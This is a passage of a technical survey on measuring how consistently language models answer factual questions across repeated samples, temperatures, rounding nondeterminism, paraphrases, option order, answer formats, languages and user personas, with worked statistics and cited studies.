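The published figure for SURE and wrong answers in the first row is 104%, an obvious misprint. The other columns imply about 10%.

Mixtral was SURE on 98 to 99% of the items at every temperature, and on 29% of all items it was SURE but wrong. If all these errors came from arbitrary preferences, Mixtral would also have got about 10% of the items right by luck, or one in seven of those it steadily got right. Repetition alone cannot show whether the real figure is close to 10% or to zero.

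DeepSeek 7B was steadily wrong on even more items at temperature 0.3, but most of its errors, unlike Mixtral's, became unsteady at temperature 1. A researcher looking for firm false beliefs would therefore find many candidates in both models at temperature 0.3, but far fewer in DeepSeek at temperature 1.

Raising the temperature on this test led to fewer SURE answers, but a larger share of them were right. Llama 3 8B was SURE on far fewer items, and the share it got right rose from 81% to 94%. On MedQA, raising the temperature often left this share about the same or lowered it. Some models' SURE answers there were right only slightly more often than the 20% expected from an arbitrary preference among five options. At temperature 0.3, Mistral 7B Instruct was SURE on 79% of the questions, but only 29% of those answers were right.

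The oldest model, Llama 1 7B, was SURE on about 20% of MedQA, or roughly 255 items, and wrong on all of them. Arbitrary but repeated choices would have been right on about 50. The model may have been repeating an output that was not a valid option.

Average accuracy hid most of these differences because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. Llama 3 8B's score had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points between runs at temperature 0.3, although the model was UNSURE on nearly half the items. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) likewise reports that scores differed by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs.

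Pinhanez and colleagues describe a SURE model as equivalent to one that gives its answer at a rate of 0.99. They calculate that a model with that rate passes the nine-of-ten rule 99.6% of the time, but models with much lower rates can also pass. After nine identical answers out of ten, the 95% lower bound on the rate is about 0.61, and after ten out of ten it is still only 0.74. Showing that the rate is at least 0.99 at the same confidence level takes 299 identical answers. The SURE label is still a useful description of the ten samples, but ten samples are too few to establish a rate of 0.99.

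### Repetition with newer models

The larger models in this study were much steadier than the small ones, and later work mostly agrees. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens in a game and an even chance of winning 20 or nothing. It varied the fixed amount from 5 to 15 and repeated each choice 50 times at temperature 1. It then estimated the fixed amount at which each model was indifferent between the two options, and how much that amount varied. The standard deviation was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. By this measure Claude was the least steady of the four, although the accompanying text describes it as the most stable.

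Newer OpenAI models were generally steadier than older ones. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest this is because the newer models more often calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the higher one. A model can't calculate the name of a capital city, so the result may not apply to questions about facts.

Other studies have reported high agreement under conditions that favour it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models judged the same material five times, and the score was the share of judgments that matched the model's most common one. GPT-5 scored 0.90, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.95, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.96, with only 14 to 25 cases per model. If there are two possible judgments, even choosing by coin toss would score 0.69 on average.

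*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer as survey respondents and repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another, so a temperature this low doesn't guarantee consistent answers.

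A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. Each participant wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement less often, in 62% of cases, but was wrong in only 36% of them.

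On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tested it, so these errors did not come from one particular prompt. A smaller check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found similar overconfidence. GPQA requires difficult reasoning, and the error rates would be much lower for well-known facts.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found the same problem with trivia and school science. They counted an error as self-consistent if a greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all gave the same wrong answer, even if worded differently. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeating a question is therefore less useful for finding larger models' mistakes, because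 a greater share of them are self-consistent.

A second model can reveal some self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. But Ding found that GPT and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option more often than chance would explain, so agreement between models can also reflect a shared mistake.

Outside trivia, a model's answers can be consistent but completely inaccurate. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models selected genes from experimental results and gave nearly the same list on every run. Some of these lists shared no genes with the list from a standard statistical analysis.

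### Variation at temperature zero

Models often produce different text when given the same prompt again, even at temperature zero, which should make the output identical. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings that should have removed randomness. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup>. The computer returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts first.

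A server usually processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the batch's size. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of a model's calculations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of chips and the numerical precision also change greedy outputs, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

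Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight. Queens is part of New York City, so the model had not contradicted itself, but a word-for-word comparison would have counted a difference.

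Rounding can change a greedy answer only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 predictions by a small Qwen model processing each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%). In all 62, the top two tokens' scores were less than 0.05 apart, which corresponds to probabilities of about 51% and 49% if no other token competes.

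The number of changes depended on the numerical format. On one type of chip, there were none in a 32-bit format, 45 in a 16-bit format, and 320 in bfloat16, a coarser format that many services use. Nearly all the disturbances in bfloat16 were too small to reverse a lead greater than about 59% to 41%.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, observed the same pattern in token probabilities. They ran prompts 50 times alongside changing sets of other prompts, on four models and four types of chip. Rounding noticeably changed probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, but had very little effect on those near 0 or 1. Rounding should therefore almost never change a one-word answer that the model gives a 99% probability.

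Rounding is more likely to change some part of a longer text. In another experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, changing the batch size altered some part of 53.8% of a small model's written solutions to school mathematics problems. One different token early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

Ten repeated greedy answers are therefore not ten independent samples, and the lower bounds from the binomial distribution do not apply. A model that favours Canberra over Sydney by 60% to 40% would probably answer Canberra all ten times. A change at temperature zero suggests a near tie, but the answer may stay the same only because of the set-up. For example, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found slight shifts in over half the predictions for texts of 256 tokens, but none for texts of 512 tokens at any of three batch sizes.

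Researchers can remove the variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines Lab used such software, all 1,000 of its texts were identical, though in a separate speed test the work took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Fixing the order makes an experiment easier to reproduce, but it doesn't widen the gap between two nearly tied answers.

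### When ten answers are really one sample

The binomial calculation also fails above temperature zero if the samples are not independent. Each sample needs a new conversation, because if a question is asked ten times in one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input and it may repeat them.

Repeated answers can also match because the requests share a random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. LMSYS's software lets users set a seed for each request, so that a model gives the same answer even at a high temperature. A researcher who asks a question ten times with the same seed therefore has only one independent sample.

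A provider could also store a model's response and return it when the same prompt arrives again, in which case ten identical answers would again be a single sample. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because these services may cache responses without disclosing it.

One way to check whether repeated answers come from a cache is to ask for a sentence of explanation after each answer. At temperature 1, ten explanations that match word for word would be suspicious. Adding a different meaningless number to each prompt should bypass a simple cache, but the researcher would no longer be repeating exactly the same question.

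Many services also store the intermediate calculations for a prompt they have already processed. Reusing them saves time, but the answer can still vary because the model draws new tokens each time. Thinking Machines Lab notes that this reuse can change the order of additions, and therefore the rounding.

### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons in writing first, its final answer depends on which line of reasoning it happens to take. The answer rate is then an average over all these lines:

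*p* = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(reasoning *r*) · P(answer | *r*).

Suppose 70% of the possible lines of reasoning lead to Canberra and 30% to Sydney, and the model follows each to its conclusion 99% of the time. The model would then answer Canberra with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%. If a researcher reused one line of reasoning that led to Canberra and drew ten final answers from it, all ten would be Canberra in about 90% of such tests. Measuring the real spread of answers requires new reasoning for each sample.

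Reasoning can narrow or widen this spread. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made models trained for it, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, more likely to get a question right at least once in eight samples, and also more likely to get it right nearly every time. Prompting GPT-4.1 to reason step by step had a smaller effect in the same direction, but the same kind of prompting made the larger Gemma 3 models less reliable. Training to reason may explain the difference, but these models also differ in size and in other parts of their training.

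In Ding's study, prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason made its answers more accurate but not more consistent. Average agreement on GPQA was 80% without reasoning and 79% with it, but the error rate among answers with at least 80% agreement fell from 39% to 28%. The same level of agreement can therefore correspond to different error rates, depending on whether the model reasoned first.

### Choosing a temperature and a number of samples

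A low temperature makes a moderate preference look like near certainty. If a model favours Canberra over Sydney by 80% to 20% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.3 changes the split to 99% to 1%. A test that requires at least nine of ten samples to agree would then be passed almost every time, instead of 38% of the time. Tan and colleagues' 15 matching samples at temperature 0.5 imply that the model gives that answer at least 82% of the time at that temperature. If the model is choosing between two one-token answers, the equivalent minimum at temperature 1 is only about 68%.

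Temperature 1 is the better default for measuring a preference because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the main experiment uses another temperature, the researcher should select facts at that temperature too, or an effect of temperature could look like a change of belief. Some leading models don't let researchers set the temperature. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) used each provider's default settings because the services had no equivalent temperature control. In such cases, if one model answers more steadily than another, the difference may come partly from their settings.

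Some studies combine greedy and sampled answers. For each four-option question, *LUMOS* (2026) takes one greedy answer and ten samples at temperature 1, and reports the share of the 11 that match the most common answer. Keeping them separate, as SliCK does, is better because the greedy answer shows which option is most likely and the samples show how much more likely it is than the others.

The right number of samples depends on whether the researcher wants to describe a whole dataset or single facts. Calderon and colleagues chose eight per question by bootstrapping, or redrawing samples from results already collected. They did this 1,000 times for each number of samples and measured the variation in the share of facts that had more than half their answers correct.

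With eight samples, the share barely changes because chance errors largely cancel out across 2,150 facts. For a single fact, however, a model that answers correctly 60% of the time has only a 59% chance of getting more than four of eight answers right. The rule counts a fact as known only if the model does this on four different questions. If the model answers correctly 80% of the time on all four, and the results are independent, the fact still fails about 21% of the time. Bootstrapping shows how much a result would vary, but it does not correct a rule that misses the same kind of fact in every run.

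For a list of individual known facts, 20 samples are much better than ten. A rule that allows one exception in 20 lets through 7% of questions with an answer rate of 0.8, while a rule that allows one in ten lets through 38%. The 20-sample rule still keeps 98% of questions with a rate of 0.99. Researchers can stop sampling a question as soon as two answers differ from the reference answer, because it can no longer pass, and draw new samples of the facts they keep instead.

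## Answers under new wording, option order and answer format

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how consistently it answers that wording, but not whether it would give the same answer to a reworded version. Suppose a researcher asks two models for the capital of Australia in four wordings, ten times per wording, and counts how often each model answers Canberra.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Total | Variance between wordings | Variance within wordings |
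|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 of 40 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Model B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 of 40 | 0.0025 | 0.185 |

If each answer of "Canberra" counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the variance of the 40 results is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for both models. The variance between wordings is the average squared distance between each wording's answer rate and the overall rate of 0.75. For model A, this is (3 × 0.25<sup>2</sup> + 0.75<sup>2</sup>) / 4 = 0.1875, which is all of its variance. The variance within wordings is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the answer rate for one wording. For model B, this is (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.21) / 4 = 0.185.

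The remaining 0.0025 is not evidence that wording affects model B's answers. With ten samples per wording, chance alone would produce an average variance between wordings of about 0.014, even if the model's true rate were 75% under every wording.

Model A always gives the same answer to a given wording, so the researcher should check whether the fourth wording is ambiguous or asks something slightly different. If it is a fair paraphrase, Model A does not meet any definition of belief that covers all four wordings. Model B moderately prefers Canberra under every wording.

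### Separating facts, prompts and samples

A dataset adds a third source of variation, because a model knows some facts better than others. Let *p<sub>ij</sub>* be the rate of correct answers to fact *i* under prompt *j*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* the average of these rates over all prompts. The variance of single graded answers *Y* is then

Var(*Y*) = Var<sub>*i*</sub>(*p<sub>i</sub>*) + E<sub>*i*</sub>[Var<sub>*j*</sub>(*p<sub>ij</sub>*)] + E<sub>*ij*</sub>[*p<sub>ij</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>ij</sub>*)],

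where E stands for an average. The first term is variation between facts, the second is variation between prompts for the same fact, and the third is variation between samples for the same fact and prompt.

The second term mixes two effects. A prompt may lower the rate on every fact, perhaps because its instructions are confusing, or it may change the answers only on particular facts. A general drop suggests a bad prompt, while changes on particular facts reveal more about belief because they show which answers depend on the form of the question.

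Estimating all of this requires a crossed design, in which the model answers every fact under every prompt at least twice. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) sets out such a design for models that rate language learners' responses. It draws on generalizability theory, a framework for estimating how far a score obtained under one set of conditions would hold under others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Templates suit a crossed design because the same template fits every fact in a relation. If the researcher rewords each question separately, "wording 2" means something different for each fact, and the researcher cannot tell a bad prompt from an effect on particular facts.

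With only one sample per combination, sampling noise looks like an effect of the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in popular tests with typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases, and graded one answer to each version. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most of the openly available models, and over a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They describe these figures as upper bounds because a single run can't separate the effect of the changes from sampling noise. Similarly, a researcher who tried 40 wordings once each on models A and B would expect about 30 correct answers from both, and could not tell the models apart.

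The share of variance due to prompts also depends on how much results vary between facts. If a model gets nearly every question right, that variation is small, and prompts can account for a large share of a small total. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this happened on MMLU (the general knowledge test that MMLU-Redux corrects) and GPQA. It will also happen with any list of known facts, because the researcher has already removed the facts that the model gets wrong. It is therefore better to report how often answers change as well as the share of variance.

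Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a far smaller effect on MMLU. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and prompts explained only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Milder changes to the prompt may be part of the reason, but Messing also measured a different quantity. For one model at one temperature, a simplified version of Messing's formula for the variance of an average score is

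σ²<sub>fact</sub> / *N* + σ²<sub>prompt</sub> / *V* + σ²<sub>fact×prompt</sub> / (*NV*) + σ²<sub>sample</sub> / (*NVR*),

with *N* facts, *V* prompts and *R* samples per combination. Effects on particular facts largely cancel out over thousands of facts, so a leaderboard score can be stable while many individual answers change.

This does not help a researcher studying a single fact. The variance of that fact's estimated answer rate is (σ²<sub>prompt</sub> + σ²<sub>fact×prompt</sub>) / *V* + σ²<sub>sample</sub> / (*VR*), where *V* is the number of wordings and *R* is the number of samples per wording. Taking more samples of each wording reduces only the last term. With forty samples of one wording, model A's estimated rate would be either 100% or 0%, depending on the wording. On a fixed budget, adding wordings is usually better than adding samples per wording, as long as each wording gets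 at least a few samples.

### From ParaRel to WikiProfile

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early test of consistency across paraphrases. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation. For example, a model should complete both "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with "Showtime". The team started with LAMA's templates, added patterns from an earlier collection and from Wikipedia sentences, and wrote others. In a check of 156 paraphrases, graduate students agreed with the team on 95.5%.

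Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and related models on the 31 relations in which each subject has only one correct object. They restricted the possible answers to objects that occur in the relation and took each model's top-ranked answer, so random sampling did not affect the results. The table compares BERT-large with a rule that always gives the relation's most common answer.

| Measure | BERT-large | Most common answer |
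|---|---|---|
| Correct with at least one pattern | 65.7% | 23.2% |
| Correct with LAMA's original pattern | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Correct with every pattern | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| Pairs of patterns that give the same answer | 61.1% | 100% |

BERT-large got 30% to 66% of the facts right, depending on the measure. The last row is a demanding measure, because if one of four patterns produces a different answer from the other three, only three of the six pairs agree. BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than on the rest (48.1%).

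*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) criticises such collections for lacking variety. ParaRel, for instance, treats "[X] works as [Y]" and "[X], who works as [Y]" as separate patterns. Collections mined from text are more varied but less accurate; one includes "[X] to meet [Y]" as a way of stating where someone works.

MyriadLAMA was an attempt to get both variety and accuracy. *BELIEF*, an anonymous draft of the same work, explains that the team wrote five templates for each of 41 relations and had GPT-4 paraphrase each template 19 times. After human checks, there were 4,100 templates. The team also added alternative names, such as "UK" and "Britain" for the United Kingdom.

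The BELIEF metrics cover average accuracy, how much accuracy varies with the choice of prompts, agreement between prompts, and overconfidence. To measure the variation, the team drew one template at random for each relation, calculated accuracy, and repeated this 50,000 times. BERT-large averaged 11.2%. Its accuracy ranged from 2.8% to 20.8% across the draws, but the standard deviation was only 2.3 percentage points, so most draws were much closer to the average.

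The choice of templates also affected comparisons between models. With LAMA's single templates, BERT-large and a version trained to fill in whole words were both about 24.5% accurate. When accuracy was averaged over MyriadLAMA's templates, the whole-word version scored 13.7% and BERT-large 11.2%, but the whole-word version's answers agreed across prompts only 8.4% of the time, compared with 18.0% for BERT-large.

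These agreement figures are far below ParaRel's 61.1%, partly because BELIEF lets models answer with any word in their vocabulary. It measures agreement by comparing words, so "UK" and "Britain" would count as a disagreement.

The results for WikiProfile were different. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational wordings of the direct and reverse questions and of their multiple-choice versions. They tested 13 models with and without reasoning, which required 104 statistical tests. None showed a significant effect of phrasing after correction for the number of tests.

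However, the tests compared overall success rates. If a model passed 1,500 of the 2,150 facts in each phrasing, but 150 of those passed only in the formal version and another 150 only in the conversational one, the rates would be identical even though the result depended on the wording for 300 facts. The correction also makes each test stricter. If the tests treated the two sets of answers as independent, a gap of up to about five percentage points could have gone undetected in any one comparison. WikiProfile's results therefore suggest that neither style is harder overall, but they do not show that individual answers stay the same when a question is reworded.

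### Have models improved, or are the paraphrases milder?

The change since 2021 could reflect better models or easier paraphrases. WikiProfile's paraphrases are mild, because Gemini wrote both versions and the names that identify the fact stay the same.

*Brittlebench* offers some evidence that paraphrases written by models are easy. GPT-4o produced three kinds of paraphrase, and even the most damaging kind lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by at most 1.2 points for six open models. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was an exception, losing 5.7 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing under paraphrase, but its accuracy fell by 21.6 points when extra characters, such as quotation marks, were added around the prompt. Its stability under paraphrase therefore probably did not come from an unusually firm grasp of the facts. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models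 may be robust to paraphrase, or that GPT-4o may have put the questions into more standard language that models find easier.

However, GPT-4 wrote 95% of MyriadLAMA's templates, and BERT's answers still varied greatly. BERT often failed to treat two sentences as the same request, a mistake current models rarely make. Both explanations are therefore probably partly right. Testing current models on MyriadLAMA's more varied templates, with several samples for each template, would help show how much each explanation contributes.

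Paraphrases of questions about known facts are safest when they come from several sources, including people, and differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. Someone also needs to check that they have the same meaning, because a model can give different answers to "Where was she born?" and "Where does she come from?" without contradicting itself.

### Option order

A model can favour an option because of its place in the list (position bias) or because of its label (letter bias). Researchers can separate the two by keeping the options in order and reversing the letters, so that the list runs from D to A. A model that favours the first option will still choose it, while a model that favours the letter A will choose the last one. *Brittlebench* lists a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that distinguished these biases. Messing notes that by 2024 Alzahrani and colleagues had found that small changes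 in option order could move a model by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard.

Models also favour certain answer positions when they write questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, and almost every model put it at D too rarely. When the prompt did not ask for letters, the correct answer moved towards first place. If the model that writes a test and the model that takes it favour the same position, the second model's score will be too high.

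*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the correct option's position affects answers by running all of MMLU four times, with the correct option always at A, then B, then C, then D. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst position. All models answered at temperature zero. "Examples" are solved questions at the start of the prompt.

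| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusions that larger models are less biased and that reasoning nearly removes the problem. The smallest model was clearly the worst, but among the others, size did not reliably predict bias. When answering directly, Qwen3 235B had almost twice the gap of Qwen3 8B, and DeepSeek V4 had five times the gap of its predecessor. Reasoning helped most models, but GPT-5.2 had its largest gap when it reasoned after seeing examples.

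The bias was often stronger in languages other than English, even with reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese. Qwen3 32B's was 29.5 points in Arabic, compared with 2.9 in English.

If accuracy differs by 8.1 points between two positions, the model got at least 8.1% of the questions right in only one of them. The true share could be much higher, because questions it gets right only at A can offset those it gets right only at D.

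The usual remedy is to rotate the options so that the correct answer appears in each position equally often. Calderon and colleagues did this for WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions, putting the correct option in each of the four positions twice over eight samples. A model that always chose A would be right only twice, well short of the required majority.

Rotating the options balances position bias but does not remove it. If a model chooses Canberra when it is in any of the first three places but not when it is last, it will be right in six samples out of eight. A model that wavers regardless of order can get the same score. Comparing results by position can separate the two, but two samples per position are too few to do so reliably. Four or five per position would be a reasonable minimum.

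Rotation also doesn't remove habits that depend on content, such as always picking the longest option, or fix weak distractors. A model that can rule out two options and guesses at random between the other two has a 36% chance of being right more than four times in eight. In a simple rotation, the options also keep the same neighbours, apart from the break between the end of the list and the start. If Sydney always follows Canberra, testing whether Canberra is less likely to be chosen when Sydney comes first would require more of the 24 possible orders.

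### Recognising an answer and producing it

Questions without options avoid these problems, but models find some of them harder. In WikiProfile, nearly all of the 13 models had more trouble with reverse questions than with direct ones when they had to produce the answer. When they were given options, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well in both directions. For example, a model might be unable to name the band Bobby Paterson formed but still pick Love and Money from a list.

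Calderon and colleagues checked whether their selection of facts had caused this pattern. Their main comparison used only encoded facts, and the test for encoding asks for the same answer as the direct question, which might favour the direct question. The pattern remained when they included all facts, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places. For the larger models, 40 to 50% of failures were on the reverse questions alone. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from nine percentage points to two.

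They conclude that models store the link in both directions but often cannot retrieve it in reverse. However, each direction has its own distractors, and those for the reverse questions may have been weaker. To check this, one could remove the identifying details from the question and show the model the options. If it still chose Love and Money more than a quarter of the time, it would be relying partly on clues in the options.

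Answer length also matters. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) introduces SLAQ, a dataset with five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics. Half the topics are among the most viewed pages and half among the least viewed. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered each question separately and then answered all five in a single longer response, using greedy decoding throughout.

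The two answers were either both right or both wrong for about 73 to 78% of the facts. This includes cases where the model gave two different wrong answers, so the answers may have matched less often. All the models were wrong in both formats more often than they were right in both. If this share was 75% for the least accurate model, it would have been right in both formats on about 12% of the facts and wrong in both on 63%.

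Grading errors explain some of the measured misalignment. The grader agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its errors were independent, a perfectly aligned model would have scored about 88% on alignment, and a measured misalignment of 25% would mean a true rate of about 17%.

Accuracy in the longer responses fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to having to handle several requests at once. The later questions may also have been harder, and asking them in a different order would help to test this. Models were more likely to be right after a run of correct answers (57% after four) and less likely after a run of errors (24% after three). One answer may influence the next, but the same pattern would appear if a model knew some topics better than others.

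### Which format is better evidence of belief?

Answering an open question correctly is stronger evidence that a model believes a fact than choosing the answer from a list, because an open question offers fewer clues and guessing rarely works. Failure is easier to interpret with a list. A model that cannot pick out Love and Money from a list probably doesn't believe that Paterson formed the band, whereas a model that cannot produce the name may only have failed to retrieve it. A model that recognises an answer it cannot produce is most accurately described as having a belief that shows up only in some situations.

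Longer answers are closest to how people use models and to the statements that researchers examine for lies, but they are also where a mismatch in format can distort results the most. Suppose a small model is right on 45% of short questions and 38% of the same questions in longer answers, and that correctness truly differs on 17% of the facts. The model is then right only in the short format on 12% of the facts, which is more than a quarter of those it appeared to know. A researcher who established beliefs with short questions and looked for lies in longer texts would find apparent contradictions on all of that 12%, although nothing had given the model a reason to deceive. Larger models and stricter filters should reduce the problem, but ruling it out requires a neutral baseline in the same format as the main test.

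### The same fact in different languages

*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) extended ParaRel to 45 languages besides English. Two multilingual models gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases in English, and even less consistent answers to paraphrases within each of the other languages.

*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answers agree across languages. It contains 58,807 facts from Wikidata, each with a four-option question in 12 languages. Von Rad and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models on 2,039 of these facts.

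| | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nine widely supported languages | 46.7% | 54.2% |
| Average accuracy, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili | 37.5% | 42.3% |
| Facts right in all 12 languages | 1.7% | 5.3% |

The last row amounts to about 35 and 108 facts. If success in each language were independent, each model would be expected to get fewer than one fact right in all 12, so some of the models' knowledge is shared across languages. But requiring 12 correct answers is strict. Even a model that was right 95% of the time in each language, independently, would get only 54% of the facts right in all of them. Position bias, which differs between languages, may lower the figures further.

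Agreement between answers in one format may not carry over to another. Von Rad and colleagues trained the Qwen model with DCO, a method that brings its answer probabilities in different languages closer together. The share of facts it answered correctly in all 12 languages rose from 5.3% to 11.8%, but its accuracy on a separate test with free-form answers hardly changed.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested four newer models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick, with open questions. For each fact, the models gave ten answers at temperature 0.8 and ten at 1.2, with randomly chosen templates. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution, averaged 0.13 between answers in Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between answers in Bulgarian and Korean. The distance was 0.13 for capitals but about 0.4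 for occupations and cities of origin.

The distance can be above zero even when a model's answer probabilities are the same in both languages. If a model chose between two answers at 80% to 20% in both, ten samples from each language would typically be more than 0.1 apart by chance. Comparing two sets of samples in the same language would show how much of the distance is noise. Some people have several occupations, which may also contribute to the high figure for that category.

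The wording of the answer options can also widen the gap between a model's scores in different languages. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) introduces ParaEval, a method that scores several paraphrases of each option and uses the best score. On tests of science and common sense, this narrowed the gap between English and Spanish, even for models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

A wrong answer in Swahili could therefore mean that the model lacks the fact, does not understand the question or does not know the Swahili form of a name. Researchers can test understanding by putting the answer in a short Swahili passage before the question. If the model still fails, its answer without the passage is weak evidence of what it believes.

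### The same question from different users

A model may also change its answer according to who seems to be asking. In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They repeated each request with descriptions of 100 invented people, giving their age, sex, education, occupation and other details. They then converted each response into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the average similarity between responses to different people. A score of 1 would mean that all the vectors pointed in the same direction.

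The average score was 0.866, and individual models ranged from 0.790 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.907 for Grok 3. Newer models were not reliably more consistent. For example, Grok 3 scored higher than Grok 4, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored higher than Claude Opus 4.1. Topic averages ranged from 0.787 for the job market to 0.895 for the leaders of the G7 countries.

These scores are weak evidence of whether models believe different things when talking to different people. There are many true facts about the job market, so two lists can differ without conflicting. In an example from Banyas and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B told one person that older workers' participation was rising steadily, and told another that it was recovering from a sharp fall during the pandemic. Those accounts differ in emphasis, but both could be true. Contradictory statements, such as "unemployment rose" and "unemployment fell", can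 also have similar numerical representations.

The scores also include ordinary sampling variation, because the models ran at their default temperatures and every comparison was between responses to different people. If ten responses to the same person also had an average similarity of 0.87, the descriptions would have had no measurable effect.

Questions with a single answer would give a clearer result. A researcher could ask for the capital of Australia ten times with each of several user descriptions and ten times with none, then separate the variance in answers between descriptions from the variance within each, as with the four wordings. Since the descriptions give no reason to change the answer, it would be strong evidence that the model adapts its factual answers to its audience if it consistently answered differently for one kind of user.

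## Agreement across related questions and decisions

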